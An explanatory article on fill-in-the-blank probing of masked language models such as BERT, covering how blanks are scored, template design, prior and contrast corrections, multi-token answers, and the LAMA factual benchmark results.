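# Fill-in-the-blank probing of masked language models for everyday facts, preferences and emotions

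## How a masked language model fills a blank

Fill-in-the-blank probing tests what a language model has learned from its training text. A researcher writes a sentence with a missing word, called a cloze probe, such as "My favourite food is [MASK]." The researcher then checks which words the model gives the highest probability in the gap. The method suits masked language models, which learn to predict words hidden anywhere in a text from the words on both sides. The standard example is BERT, which Google released in October 2018. RoBERTa, from 2019, keeps BERT's design but changes the training procedure.

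Researchers have used such probes to ask these models about general facts and about what people like and fear. The answers are quick to get but harder to interpret, and it helps to know how a model produces them.

### From sentence to probabilities

The software first splits the sentence into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. Common words are single tokens, and rarer words are split into several. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, including punctuation marks. The software also adds one marker at the start and another at the end, and puts a special mask token in place of the missing word.

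The model then converts each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original BERT models. This starting vector is the sum of three vectors that encode the token's identity, its position in the sequence and which of two possible text segments it belongs to. At this stage, the vector at the blank encodes little more than the fact that a word is missing there.

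In each of the next twelve layers, a mechanism called self-attention recomputes every vector from a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions, to the left and right. After the last layer, the vector at the blank depends on "favourite", "food" and "is", and on the full stop after the blank.

An output layer turns this vector into a score s(w) for every item w in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

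p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum runs over every vocabulary item v.

The model gives every item in its vocabulary a probability above zero, and these probabilities add up to one. Even when the sentence calls for a food, "the", "Tuesday" and the semicolon get probabilities along with "pizza", because nothing in the calculation limits the answer to foods. A researcher who wants to compare only foods has to supply a list of them, and there are several ways to score it.

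Leaving out the final full stop can greatly change a model's predictions. rOpenSci's *Using a Bert model to get the predictability of words*, a guide to a software package for such queries, gives the smaller BERT's predictions for the proverb "The apple doesn't fall far from the [MASK]." The model gave "tree" a probability of about 0.50, "ground" 0.14 and "sky" 0.12. Without the final full stop, it gave 0.94 to a full stop in the blank, and "tree" dropped to about one in 6,400. This happens because the blank is then in the last position, where a sentence normally has punctuation.

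The top answer can also have a low probability. *BERT base model (uncased)*, Hugging Face's documentation page for the same model, lists the results for "Hello I'm a [MASK] model." The top answer was "fashion", with a probability of 0.11, followed by "role" with 0.09. The top five words together accounted for about a third of the probability, and the rest was spread across the other 30,000 or so.

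A causal language model, by contrast, predicts the next word from the preceding words only. OpenAI's GPT worked this way in 2018, and so do the models underneath most chatbots. This is a disadvantage when the blank comes early. In "The [MASK] doesn't fall far from the tree.", BERT gave "apple" about fifty times the probability of "pear", while a causal model would have to predict the word from "The" alone. But a causal model can write text by repeatedly predicting the next word and adding it to the end. BERT has no such routine, so it cannot hold a conversation.

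### The training task

BERT's ability to fill blanks comes straight from its training. Devlin and colleagues took running text, picked 15% of the tokens at random, and trained the model to predict the originals. In 80% of these cases they put the mask token in place of the original. In 10% they put in a random token, and in the remaining 10% they left the word as it was. They added the last two variants because the mask token does not appear in most later uses of the model, and they wanted to reduce the mismatch. (A side task, which also shaped BERT, was to predict whether one stretch of text really followed another.)

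For each chosen token, the penalty in training is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the original word. If the original word was "pizza", a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (110 million in the smaller BERT) to reduce the penalty.

Suppose that in a given context the word w fills the gap in a share q(w) of cases. The average penalty is then −Σ q(w) log p(w), which is smallest when p(w) equals q(w) for every word. So training pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text. But most sentences longer than a few words occur only once, which leaves no proportion to copy. The model has to pool similar contexts, and the training rule doesn't specify which similarities should count.

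About 800 million words of BERT's training text came from BooksCorpus, a collection of 11,038 unpublished books, and 2.5 billion came from English Wikipedia, excluding lists, tables and headers. Wikipedia therefore supplied about three-quarters of the words, but encyclopedia articles rarely mention the author's favourite food, so whatever BERT learned about that phrase probably came mostly from the books.

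Because the model is trained to fill in blanks, a researcher can query it without further training. Devlin and colleagues meant BERT mainly as a starting point for fine-tuning, in which an engineer adds a new output layer and trains the model further on labelled examples of some task, such as sorting reviews into good and bad. Probing is appealing largely because it skips this step. If a researcher first trained the model on thousands of questions and answers about food, it would be hard to tell whether a good answer came from the original training text or from the extra training.

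Fill-in-the-blank probes resemble the training input closely, but not perfectly. During training, mask tokens replaced about 12% of the tokens (80% of the 15% selected), so a sentence with a blank is similar to what the model was trained on. A short sentence on its own is less similar, because Devlin and colleagues drew long continuous passages from whole documents. Hugging Face reports that the limit was 128 tokens for most of the training and 512 for the rest.

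### Blanks filled by people

Wilson L. Taylor introduced the fill-in-the-blank exercise in *Journalism Quarterly* in 1953, long before masked language models, as a measure of how readable a text is. The tester deletes words from a passage at regular intervals, such as every fifth or seventh word, and asks people to restore them. The more of the original words they restore, the more readable the passage.

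Taylor took the name "cloze" from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the way people complete a familiar but unfinished shape. McKamey (2006), in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, quotes Taylor's example "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", in which almost anyone can supply "ducks". McKamey also tested the analogy on 48 students of English as a second language. Scores on grammar and reading tests were good indicators of how well the students filled the blanks, but scores on tests of closure, such as recognising a picture from fragments, were not.

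Taylor distinguished the cloze procedure from the sentence-completion test, in which the examiner picks the blanks to find out whether someone knows particular things. Matuschak's note *Taylor, W. L. (1953). “Cloze Procedure”* reproduces the passage. By Taylor's standard, "My favourite food is [MASK]." is a sentence-completion item, because somebody chose the blank. BERT's training is closer to the original cloze test, because it deletes words without regard to their content and counts only the original word as correct.

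Psychologists later used the test to measure words instead of texts. They show a group of people a sentence without its last word, and the share who supply a given word is that word's cloze probability. *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing* (Špetla and Foltýnek, 2026) quotes this definition from a 1984 paper by Kutas and Hillyard, who studied how the brain responds to expected and unexpected words.

In *Completion norms for 3085 English sentence contexts*, Peelle, Miller and colleagues (2020) collected cloze probabilities online from at least 100 people per sentence. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", 43% wrote "hive", 19% "swarm" and 9% "bee". For "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", 94% wrote "sour". Such strong agreement is unusual. In the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database*, which covers 619 German sentences, the cloze probability of the most common answer averaged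 0.46 and ranged from 0.05 to 1.

Human cloze probabilities look like a model's softmax output, but they are produced differently. "Hive" has 0.43 because 43 people in a hundred wrote it. A model produces its whole list in one pass, and the only people its probabilities reflect are those who wrote the training text. Cloze tasks also have no time limit, so people can stop and think, and *Prediction in reading*, a 2024 review, warns that some participants give overly simple answers and others overly elaborate ones.

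Peelle and colleagues asked people for the first word that came to mind. Someone who completes "My favourite food is" under that instruction may be reporting a real favourite or just writing a word that fits, and it's impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

### Three readings of an answer

Hugging Face's page lists the smaller BERT model's top completions for two sentences that differ in one word. For "The man worked as a [MASK].", the top words were "carpenter" (probability 0.10), "waiter" (0.05) and "barber" (0.05). For "The woman worked as a [MASK].", they were "nurse" (0.22), "waitress" (0.16) and "maid" (0.12).

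These figures could summarize how the training text describes men and women at work, estimate how a typical writer would continue "The woman worked as a", or reflect a belief the model itself holds about women. All three interpretations fit the numbers equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

If an answer summarises the training text, word counts from that text should predict it, and changing the text should change it. Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?*, an interactive explainer from 2021, has some evidence for both. A larger BERT ranked 1800, 1900 and 2000 among the likeliest birth years. People are no more likely to be born at the turn of a century, but round numbers are more common in books and on Wikipedia. The explainer also describes Zari, a version of BERT whose makers added copies of sentences with the gendered nouns swapped, such as "The gentleman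 doth protest too much". Unlike BERT, Zari gave nurses and doctors an equal probability of being "he" or "she". The makers had not swapped people's names, and the link between masculine names and doctors weakened only slightly. A similar test for a favourite food would be to add or remove training sentences about pizza and see whether "pizza" becomes a more or less likely answer.

The idea of a typical writer goes back to Taylor, who held that cloze scores measure how closely a writer's patterns match those the reader anticipates. On this reading, "pizza" is a guess about whoever might be writing "My favourite food is", and the model's own tastes are irrelevant. Evidence for this reading has to come from people, either from their completions of the same sentence or from their answers to a survey. Agreement between the model and people is not enough to support it, because people wrote the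 training text and a plain summary of that text could agree with them too.

Varying the writer would be more informative. If an earlier sentence establishes that the speaker is four years old, or lives in Osaka, the probabilities should shift as real people's answers do, even for combinations that the training text hardly covers. Google PAIR tried something similar with purchases in different American states. Cattle and horses were top predictions in some states, while clothes, books and art were among the most likely words for New York. Judging how accurate these predictions are would require actual sales figures.

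The claim that the model has beliefs of its own depends heavily on what "belief" means. In *FAIRBELIEF*, Setzu, Marchiori Manerba and colleagues (2024) begin with the everyday notion of a proposition that an agent holds true, then loosen it for language models. They write that a belief need not be formally encoded in the model, and is instead "a prediction we can elicit through prompting". Their example is "The girl dreams of being a", with completions such as "model", "nurse" and "princess". By this definition, any highly ranked word in any probe, including "pizza", expresses a belief. Setzu and colleagues add that such beliefs reflect the information in the data and are not the model's assessment of what is true. Beliefs in this sense are very close to a summary of the training text.

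They also describe beliefs as propositions that covertly influence a model's predictions. This is a stronger claim because it can turn out to be false. If BERT had something like a liking for pizza, its answer should stay the same when the sentence is reworded, and it should fit with its answers to related sentences, such as "I would rather eat [MASK] than soup." The liking should also affect its predictions in tasks that never mention favourites.

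Setzu and colleagues tested 21 models, including masked and causal ones, on fixed sentence patterns about people of different genders and ages. They counted how many of each model's top hundred completions appeared in a lexicon of offensive words. They left the effects on other tasks to future work and warned that the models were highly sensitive to prompt wording.

Attributing a preference requires more than attributing a belief, because someone who prefers pizza tends to choose it when there is a choice. BERT only assigns probabilities to the words that could fill a blank and never chooses between options, so evidence of choosing has to come from models that can act on an answer, or at least talk about it.

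## How probe queries are built and scored

A probe's result depends on how the researcher words the sentence and scores the model's answers. The same model can appear to favour chicken, pizza or sushi, depending on the scoring method.

### From a claim to a template

Probes of factual knowledge usually start from a database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The researcher writes a template for each relation, with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object. In Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), *How to Query Language Models?*, the relation "age" becomes "[s] is [o] years old", which yields the probe "Tiger Woods is [MASK] years old." LAMA, the 2019 set of probes that most later work builds on, has one such template per relation. A preference can also be written as a triple, with "I" as the subject and "favourite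 food" as the relation.

A template can be more ambiguous than the triple it was built from. "Neuer plays for [MASK]." has two correct answers, because the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer played for both Bayern Munich and Germany. Adolphs and colleagues addressed this by putting a completed example before the query, such as "Ronaldo plays for Portugal."

Putting another sentence before the query can change the prediction a lot. Given only "Rodmarton is a [MASK].", which leaves open what kind of thing Rodmarton is, the larger BERT model ranked "farmer" first with 3.9%, although Rodmarton is an English village. When the query followed "Nantmor is a village.", the model gave "village" 75.5%, but it could have just repeated the word. A sentence about an airport is a better test because it doesn't mention villages, and it still raised "town" to 16.9% and "village" to 14.7%.

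A template can also require a different form of a word from the one in the answer key. The LAMA template "[s] is affiliated with the [o] religion" requires "Christian", but the answer key lists "Christianity". The score for this relation rose more than any other when Adolphs and colleagues added examples to the query, so the low score without examples came partly from the template.

In many languages the words around the blank have to change too. For *X-FACTR*, Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) wrote factual templates in 23 languages. Their Russian template for "[X] was born in [Y]" has masculine, feminine and neuter forms of the verb and puts the place name in the right case. Across languages, native speakers judged an average of 88% of the resulting sentences natural and correct.

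For attitudes there is usually no database to start from, so the researcher has to decide what sentence would express the attitude. Bao, in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, a method for measuring attitudes and stereotypes with BERT-type models, argues that the sentence must state how its parts are related. "We like Peter" expresses a liking for Peter, while "Peter likes watching disaster movies" merely has "Peter" and "likes" side by side. Bao also requires grammatical sentences and recommends several parallel wordings. (One of Bao's own probes, "I [MASK] rose.", lacks an article.)

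### Where the blank goes

The blank can replace the food, as in "My favourite food is [MASK]." It can also replace the attitude, as in "I [MASK] pizza.", where the researcher compares "like" with "dislike", or the person, as in "[MASK] likes pizza.", where the options are "he" and "she".

Either the food or the verb can be left blank in a probe. If the food is blank, all foods compete for the same slot, which favors common words but may turn up foods the researcher hadn't thought of. If the verb is blank, the researcher has to supply each food, but its name can be any length. Bao's rule is that only the options for the blank need to be in the model's vocabulary, and longer phrases can go in the rest of the sentence. "I [MASK] ice cream." therefore works as a probe, even though "ice cream" doesn't fit in a single blank.

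Word frequency is also a problem for the verb version. Bao found that BERT-type models may give "like" a higher probability than "dislike" for most things. If "like" is more probable than "dislike" for pizza, this means little until the researcher compares the margin with those for other foods.

### Open vocabulary or candidate set

With an open vocabulary, the model can fill the blank with any of roughly 30,000 items. This lets the researcher see when an answer fits an unintended reading of the sentence. Jiang and colleagues sorted over 400 wrong answers from a multilingual version of BERT. In English, 22% repeated all or part of the subject, 18% were uninformative, such as "Switzerland is named after him", and 8% were the wrong type of thing, such as a decade where the sentence needed a language.

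A candidate set removes many of these errors. The researcher lists the acceptable answers and ignores everything else, which Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of factual probing, call typed querying. For a probe about the smallest country in the world, only countries would count. To turn the remaining probabilities into shares, the researcher divides each by their total:

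share(w) = p(w) / Σ p(v), where the sum runs over every candidate v.

This leaves the order of the candidates unchanged but hides their original probabilities. If chicken has 0.08, pizza 0.06 and sushi 0.004, their shares are 56%, 42% and 3%. The shares would be the same if all three probabilities were a thousand times smaller and the model had given most of its probability to words unrelated to food.

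The length of the candidate list also affects how hard the task is. In *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?*, a study of food knowledge, Zhou, Karidi and colleagues (2024) used every ingredient in the relevant part of their dataset as a candidate. They warn against comparing results across parts with different candidate lists.

Another problem is that synonyms split probability between them. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "computer" and "laptop". In a food probe, "fries" and "chips" could each score lower than "pizza" even if their combined probability is higher. Adding their probabilities would help, but the researcher would have to decide which words mean the same thing, and "chips" means different foods in Britain and America.

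### Raw probability, rank and precision

The simplest score is the raw probability p(w | s) that the model assigns to word w in the blank of sentence s. A word's rank is one plus the number of competing words with a higher probability.

If there is an answer key, the researcher can count how often the right word ranks near the top. Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of probes for which the correct word is among the k highest-ranked guesses. Adolphs and colleagues calculate it for each relation and then average over the relations:

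P@k = (1/R) Σ_r (1/n_r) Σ_i h_i

Here R is the number of relations, n_r is the number of probes for relation r, and h_i is 1 if the correct word for probe i is in the top k and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer for Tiger Woods's age, "45", ranks third, the probe counts as a success for P@3 and a failure for P@1. Each relation has equal weight, so a relation with 20 probes affects the total as much as one with 1,000.

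Precision at k (P@k) works best when each probe has one right answer. For "Germany shares a border with [MASK]", LAMA accepts only "Poland" and counts "Denmark" as an error. Dishes nearly always have more than one ingredient, so Zhou and colleagues define P@k as the share of the top k guesses that are on the dish's ingredient list. Their figures therefore aren't comparable with LAMA's, even though both are called P@k.

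The query "My favourite food is [MASK]." has no right answer, so a researcher can compare the model's ranking of words for the blank with a survey of people, or use a score that compares probabilities between sentences.

### Correcting for the prior

A word can rank high simply because it is common in any sentence of that shape. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction, which they used to study gender stereotypes. To measure how strongly BERT associates "he" with programming, they took these steps:

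1. Enter "[MASK] is a programmer" and read off the probability of "he".
2. Hide the informative word too, which gives "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and read off the probability of "he" in the first blank. This is the prior probability.
3. Divide the first figure by the second and take the logarithm.

The prior-corrected score is therefore:

log [ p(w | sentence) / p(w | sentence with the informative part hidden) ]

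A score above zero means that "programmer" raises the probability of "he". Kurita and colleagues then subtract the same score for "she". *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that dividing by the prior is meant to isolate the contribution of "programmer", because "he" may be more likely than "she" in any context if the training text refers to men more often.

Kurita and colleagues tested the score on five associations known from experiments with people, such as flowers with pleasant words and men with careers. It detected all five in BERT at a significance level of 0.01, while an older method that compares word vectors detected none. But they didn't compare the corrected score with raw probabilities, so their result doesn't show how much of the greater sensitivity came from the correction rather than from querying the blank.

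*What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) applied the same formula to everyday knowledge about objects and the rooms where people keep them. For causal language models, which have no mask token, it used unfinished sentences such as "In the {room} is usually a/an ..." and replaced the informative word with a neutral one to get the prior.

### Contrasting two sentences

A contrast score compares the same word in two sentences that differ only in the point of interest. Bao calls it the log probability ratio:

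contrast(w) = log p(w | sentence A) − log p(w | sentence B)

If a word's general frequency multiplies its probability by the same factor in two sentences, that factor cancels out in the ratio of the two probabilities, and no separate estimate of the word's prior probability is needed. For facts, Youssef and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Dong and others that compares the correct object's probability when the template states the true relation and when it states a false one.

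Bao recommends a second contrast, between words. To test a stereotype about careers, Bao uses "Most [MASK] prioritize career goals." and a matching sentence about family needs, with "men" and "women" as options. The result is the contrast score for "men" minus the contrast score for "women". The subtraction removes anything that makes one word likelier than the other in both sentences, or both words likelier in one sentence than in the other.

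### One probe, three favourite foods

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the scores can disagree. To get the prior, the researcher also masks "food", giving "My favourite [MASK] is [MASK].", and reads the model's predictions for the second blank.

| | Chicken | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in "My favourite food is [MASK]." | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Prior probability, with "food" hidden | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
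| Probability divided by prior | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Natural log of that ratio | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.69 |
| Probability in "The food I hate most is [MASK]." | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Favourite divided by hated | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Natural log of that ratio (contrast score) | 0 | 1.10 | −0.69 |

"Chicken" has the highest raw probability of any completion, but it is equally likely when the sentence is about hatred, so its high score may just reflect how often people write about chicken as a food.

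Sushi ranks first after the prior correction because its probability rises fortyfold when the word "food" appears. But "favourite" is in both versions of the sentence, so the score measures how much "food" raises each word's probability. Sushi is almost always a food, while a favourite chicken could be a pet or a cartoon character. To measure the effect of "favourite", the researcher would have to mask that word instead and use "My [MASK] food is [MASK]." as the baseline.

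Sushi's lead also depends on its very small prior. If that prior were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, sushi's ratio would be 20 and pizza would score higher.

Pizza has the highest contrast score because it is three times as likely after "My favourite food is" as after "The food I hate most is". The score measures how much better a food fits liking than hating, which is closest to what people usually mean by a preference. Sushi ranks first under the prior correction but last here, because it is twice as likely after the sentence about hating as after the one about liking.

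The two sentences in the example differ in word order as well as in attitude, so they are not an ideal pair. "The food I love most is [MASK]." and "The food I hate most is [MASK]." would match better. If the researcher hides the verb in each, the two sentences become identical, so every word has the same prior in both. Subtracting one prior-corrected score from the other then cancels the priors and gives the plain contrast score.

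Contrast scores can be misleadingly high for unlikely words. If "Tuesday" had a probability of 0.00003 in one sentence and 0.000001 in the other, its ratio would be 30 and it would rank above every food in the table. Contrast scores therefore need a candidate set or a minimum probability, and so does the prior correction. Experiments are needed to test whether either method removes the effect of word frequency.

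### Answers of more than one token

"Ice cream" can't be the top answer in any of these comparisons, because it takes up two tokens and the probe has one blank. A high probability for "ice" would not count as a preference for ice cream, since a full stop follows the blank and the completed sentence would be "My favourite food is ice."

The problem affects single words too, and it varies between models. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, note that the version of BERT that ignores capital letters has "togo" as one token, while the version that keeps them splits "Togo" into "To" and "go". Of the 194 country names they checked, a researcher who accepted only single-token answers would lose 27% with the first version, 32% with the second and 88% with RoBERTa.

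The simplest remedy is to leave out all answers longer than one token, as LAMA does. To compare several models fairly, researchers must then keep only words that are single tokens in all of them, which left LAMA with about 21,000 possible answers. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) object in *KAMEL*, another factual benchmark, that the remaining words are all very frequent, which makes the task easier. Answers to geographical probes, for example, are often countries or well-known cities and rarely villages. A food probe with this restriction would keep "chicken" but exclude "ice cream", however often it appeared in the training text.

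The single-token restriction is even more limiting in other languages. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) gives the example of the Chinese word for "library", which has three characters and takes several tokens. The paper therefore has models rank whole sentences instead of filling in a blank.

#### Adding entries to the vocabulary

*Probing Commonsense Knowledge in Pre-trained Language Models with Sense-level Precision* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2022) keeps the single blank but adds about 117,000 entries to the larger BERT model's vocabulary, one for each word sense in WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English. Many of these entries stand for phrases, such as "computer keyboard" and "ice cream", so a whole phrase can fill one blank.

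They did this without retraining the model. For each sense, they averaged the vectors that BERT produced for examples of the word in that sense, and combined this average with vectors from the sense's dictionary definition. They then fitted a linear formula that converts such vectors into the form BERT uses for its vocabulary. In a separate test, this conversion lowered accuracy by about 5%.

The new entries also separate the meanings of a word. For "A mouse wants to [MASK].", the original BERT's top answers were "play", "eat" and "talk". When Loureiro and Jorge specified the rodent, the enlarged model answered with senses of "forage", "feed" and "die". When they specified the computer device, its top three answers were two senses of "move", then one of "think".

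A larger vocabulary also gives the model more wrong answers to choose from. On the SenseLAMA probe set, the P@1 of the model with the enlarged vocabulary was 24% with about 5,000 common senses as candidates and 7% with all 117,000. The two figures come from different sets of probes, and the larger set includes many rare concepts, so the number of candidates explains only part of the drop.

Probes about desires were among the hardest. The correct answer was in the top ten for three of the 13 probes on common senses, and for one of 28 in the full set. These numbers are too small to show much about what BERT learned about desires. For these figures, Loureiro and Jorge placed a definition of the subject before each probe, which improved results considerably.

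#### Using several masks

Another approach is to use as many blanks as the answer has tokens. "My favourite food is [MASK] [MASK]." has room for "ice cream", and the researcher can read off the probability of "ice" in the first blank and "cream" in the second. Zhou and colleagues average the two. For an answer C made up of the tokens c_1 to c_d, their score is:

score(C) = (1/d) Σ p(blank i = c_i), where the sum runs over the d blanks.

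They chose the average because earlier work had found it better than other ways of combining the tokens. But the average isn't the probability of the phrase. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "ice" has 0.05 in the first blank and "cream" has 0.07 in the second. Their average is 0.06, which ties ice cream with pizza, but their product is 0.0035, which would rank it below sushi.

The product isn't right either, because the model predicts each blank independently of the word in the other. If "fried" also had a probability of 0.05 in the first blank, "fried cream" would score the same as "ice cream". Jiang and colleagues give the example "Barack Obama is a United of president by profession", in which the model filled three blanks independently.

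Two methods are meant to make the tokens fit together. One fills the blanks from left to right, so the model already has "ice" in place when it predicts the next word. The other starts with the blank that has the most confident prediction. With either method, the model can revise earlier choices.

Without a candidate set, the researcher also doesn't know how many blanks to use. Jiang and colleagues tried every number from one to five in English and chose the answer with the highest total log-probability, but that answer often had the wrong length. When they gave multilingual BERT the correct number of blanks, its accuracy rose by 75% on average across languages.

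More elaborate methods did better on long answers but worse on short ones. In English, filling all the blanks at once got 22% of the single-token facts right and 6% of the longer ones. The method that did best on the longer facts got 11% of them right, but only 9% of the single-token ones. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in", it replaced the correct "Spanish" with "his own words".

Probabilities are hard to compare between foods whose names have different numbers of tokens, because the number of blanks reveals the length of the answer. With two blanks, "ice cream" is scored relative to other two-token answers, while with one blank, "pizza" is scored relative to other single tokens.

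### Scoring whole sentences

A researcher can avoid blanks of different lengths by writing out each answer and scoring the complete sentence. For a causal language model, the sentence's log-probability is simply the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it.

A masked language model has no such formula. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use the pseudo-log-likelihood instead. They make one copy of the sentence for each token, hide a different token in each copy, and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens:

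PLL(W) = Σ log p(w_t | all other tokens in W), where the sum runs over every position t.

"My favourite food is pizza." has six tokens, counting the full stop, so the model runs six times, once per token. The method now selects the complete sentence that fits together best, as measured by the highest total score.

Salazar and colleagues used the score to choose among 100 candidate transcripts from a speech recognition system. BERT made slightly better choices than GPT-2, a causal model of similar size that OpenAI had trained on more text. So the score can pick out sensible sentences, but it is called "pseudo" because words that usually occur together make each other easy to predict, and the sum counts this advantage once for each word.

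#### The problem of split words

The effect is strongest inside words that the model splits into pieces. BERT divides "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". If two of the pieces are visible, the third is easy to guess, so a rare word can score higher than a common one. Kauf and Ivanova tested this on 782 pairs of short sentences such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". With the original method, longer sentences had higher scores on average, although they should have had lower ones because each extra token can only reduce the probability of the whole sentence.

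Their correction hides the current token and all later tokens of the same word. The model has to predict "so" without seeing any of "souvenir", then "uven" after seeing "so", and then "ir" after seeing both. This restored the expected relationship with sentence length and brought BERT's scores closer to GPT-2's. Hiding the whole word at every step also worked, but it penalized rare words too heavily.

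On a large grammar test, where models must score the correct sentence in each pair above the incorrect one, the correction raised the smaller BERT's result only from 84.2% to 84.7%. The sentences in each pair are closely matched, so the error affects them less than it would a list of foods with names of different lengths.

The correction doesn't fully solve the problem of "ice cream", because it only works within single words. When the model predicts "ice", "cream" is still unmasked. A researcher would have to treat the phrase as one unit and mask both words at the first step.

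#### Ranking sentences in BEAR

Wiland and colleagues built their benchmark, BEAR, around this kind of score. It has 7,731 factual items from 60 relations, each with a fixed list of possible answers. For the capital of Uganda, the model scores "The capital of Uganda is Kampala." and the same sentence with other capitals, including the three-word Bandar Seri Begawan. The item counts as correct if the true sentence has the highest score. BEAR scores masked models with Kauf and Ivanova's correction and causal models with the ordinary log-probability, so both types can be tested on the same items.

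In 2024, the smaller BERT got 18.4% of the items right and the larger RoBERTa got 21.5%, while random guessing would get 4.7%. Causal models of about the same size did slightly worse than RoBERTa. The best model was Llama 2, a causal model with 13 billion parameters, which got 66.9%. It was more than 35 times the size of the larger RoBERTa, so its lead is weak evidence about which type of training is better.

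Wiland and colleagues also found that averaging the token scores worked less well than adding them up. In "souvenir", the last piece is almost certain once the others are in place, so its log-probability is close to zero and pulls the average up. A single-token word such as "gift" has no such predictable piece to raise its average. Jiang and colleagues also found in 2020 that dividing by the number of tokens lowered accuracy in both English and Chinese. Zhou and colleagues' method averages plain probabilities from separate blanks, so these findings don't apply to it directly, but they are a reason to check whether it favours longer names.

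#### Which words to count

Scoring a whole sentence takes one run of the model per token. Scoring only the answer tokens takes fewer runs, but Wiland and colleagues found that it made results significantly worse. If the model's scores were true probabilities, both methods would rank the answers the same way, because the probability of the whole sentence is the probability of the template times the probability of the answer given the template, and the template is the same for every answer. Pseudo-log-likelihoods don't factor this way, so the two rankings can differ.

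A likely reason is that the full score includes the question in reverse. One of its terms is the probability of "Uganda" in "The capital of [MASK] is Kampala." A model that has difficulty predicting "Kampala" from "Uganda" may still be able to predict "Uganda" from "Kampala."

Studies of stereotypes also differ in which words they score. They use pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, and *Constructing Holistic Measures for Social Biases in Masked Language Models* (2023) describes three ways to score them. The StereoSet score masks the words that differ and averages their log-probabilities. The CrowS-Pairs score masks the shared words one at a time, leaving the differing words visible, and adds up the log-probabilities of the shared words. All Unmasked Likelihood masks nothing and averages the log-probabilities of all the words. *Dutch CrowS-Pairs* (2025) still uses the CrowS-Pairs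 score.

Applied to food, the CrowS-Pairs score would compare how well the model predicts "My", "favourite", "food" and "is" when the sentence ends in "pizza" and when it ends in "sushi". The model never has to predict the food itself, so "sushi" isn't directly penalised for being a rarer word, and a two-word name like "ice cream" needs no special treatment. As with the prior correction, how easy a food makes the rest of the sentence to predict depends partly on how strongly its name suggests the word "food".

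## Everyday facts tested against answer keys

A fill-in-the-blank probe is easiest to mark when the right word is already on record. LAMA, the 2019 set of probes mentioned above, relies on such records for facts about people and places and for common sense. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) used LAMA to test whether a language model could serve as a database. The paper defines a model as knowing a fact if it predicts the missing word in a sentence that expresses the fact, such as "Dante was born in [MASK]." A lucky guess also meets this definition, so the scores need a baseline.

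### The four parts of LAMA

Most of the probes (34,039) come from T-REx, a collection of facts from the Wikidata database matched to Wikipedia text. They cover 41 relations, such as a country's official language. Another 5,527 come from Google-RE and cover people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death. Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation in both sets.

They also took 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and rewrote them as statements. "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]." The remaining 11,458 probes come from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "birds have feathers."

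The study compared six models, including two sizes of BERT and two versions of ELMo, an older type of language model. Every model ranked only the tokens on a shared list of about 21,000. ELMo's full vocabulary had about 800,000 tokens, so without this restriction its rankings would have included far more wrong answers.

Petroni and colleagues also calculated a frequency baseline, which shows how well a model could do by giving the same answers to every probe of a relation. The baseline ranks words by how often they are the right answer in the test itself. If "English" were the answer to a quarter of the official-language probes, always guessing "English" would score 25%.

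The table gives P@1 in per cent:

| Part of LAMA | Frequency baseline | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 4.4 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | 22.0 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | 4.8 | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | – | 14.1 | 17.4 |

The larger BERT had the best overall score of the six models on every part. On T-REx, though, a fixed guess for each relation scored 22%, so a good part of BERT's 32.3% could come from knowing which answers are common. On ConceptNet, a fixed guess scored less than 5%, and BERT scored four times as high.

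The T-REx average also hides large differences between relations. Where each subject has one object and each object has one subject, as with countries and capitals, the larger BERT got 74.5% and the baseline got 1.8%. Only 937 probes were of this kind. Another 13,096 tested relations in which a subject can have several objects and an object can have several subjects. On those, BERT got 24.3%, barely above the baseline's 22.0%. On birth dates, it got 1.4%, slightly below the baseline's 1.9%.

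A right answer may not show that the model learned the particular fact. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK].", the larger BERT gave Rome and Florence about 0.17 each, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. The correct answer is Florence, but anyone who recognised the name as Italian could have produced the same list. Petroni and colleagues similarly say that on Google-RE, BERT may have picked up which words tend to occur together.

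Some researchers call their fill-in-the-blank scores a lower bound on what a model knows, because another wording of the same query sometimes works better. The scores do miss facts that the model has learned but the template fails to bring out. However, guesses based on names or common answers can raise a score, so it may also overstate what the model knows.

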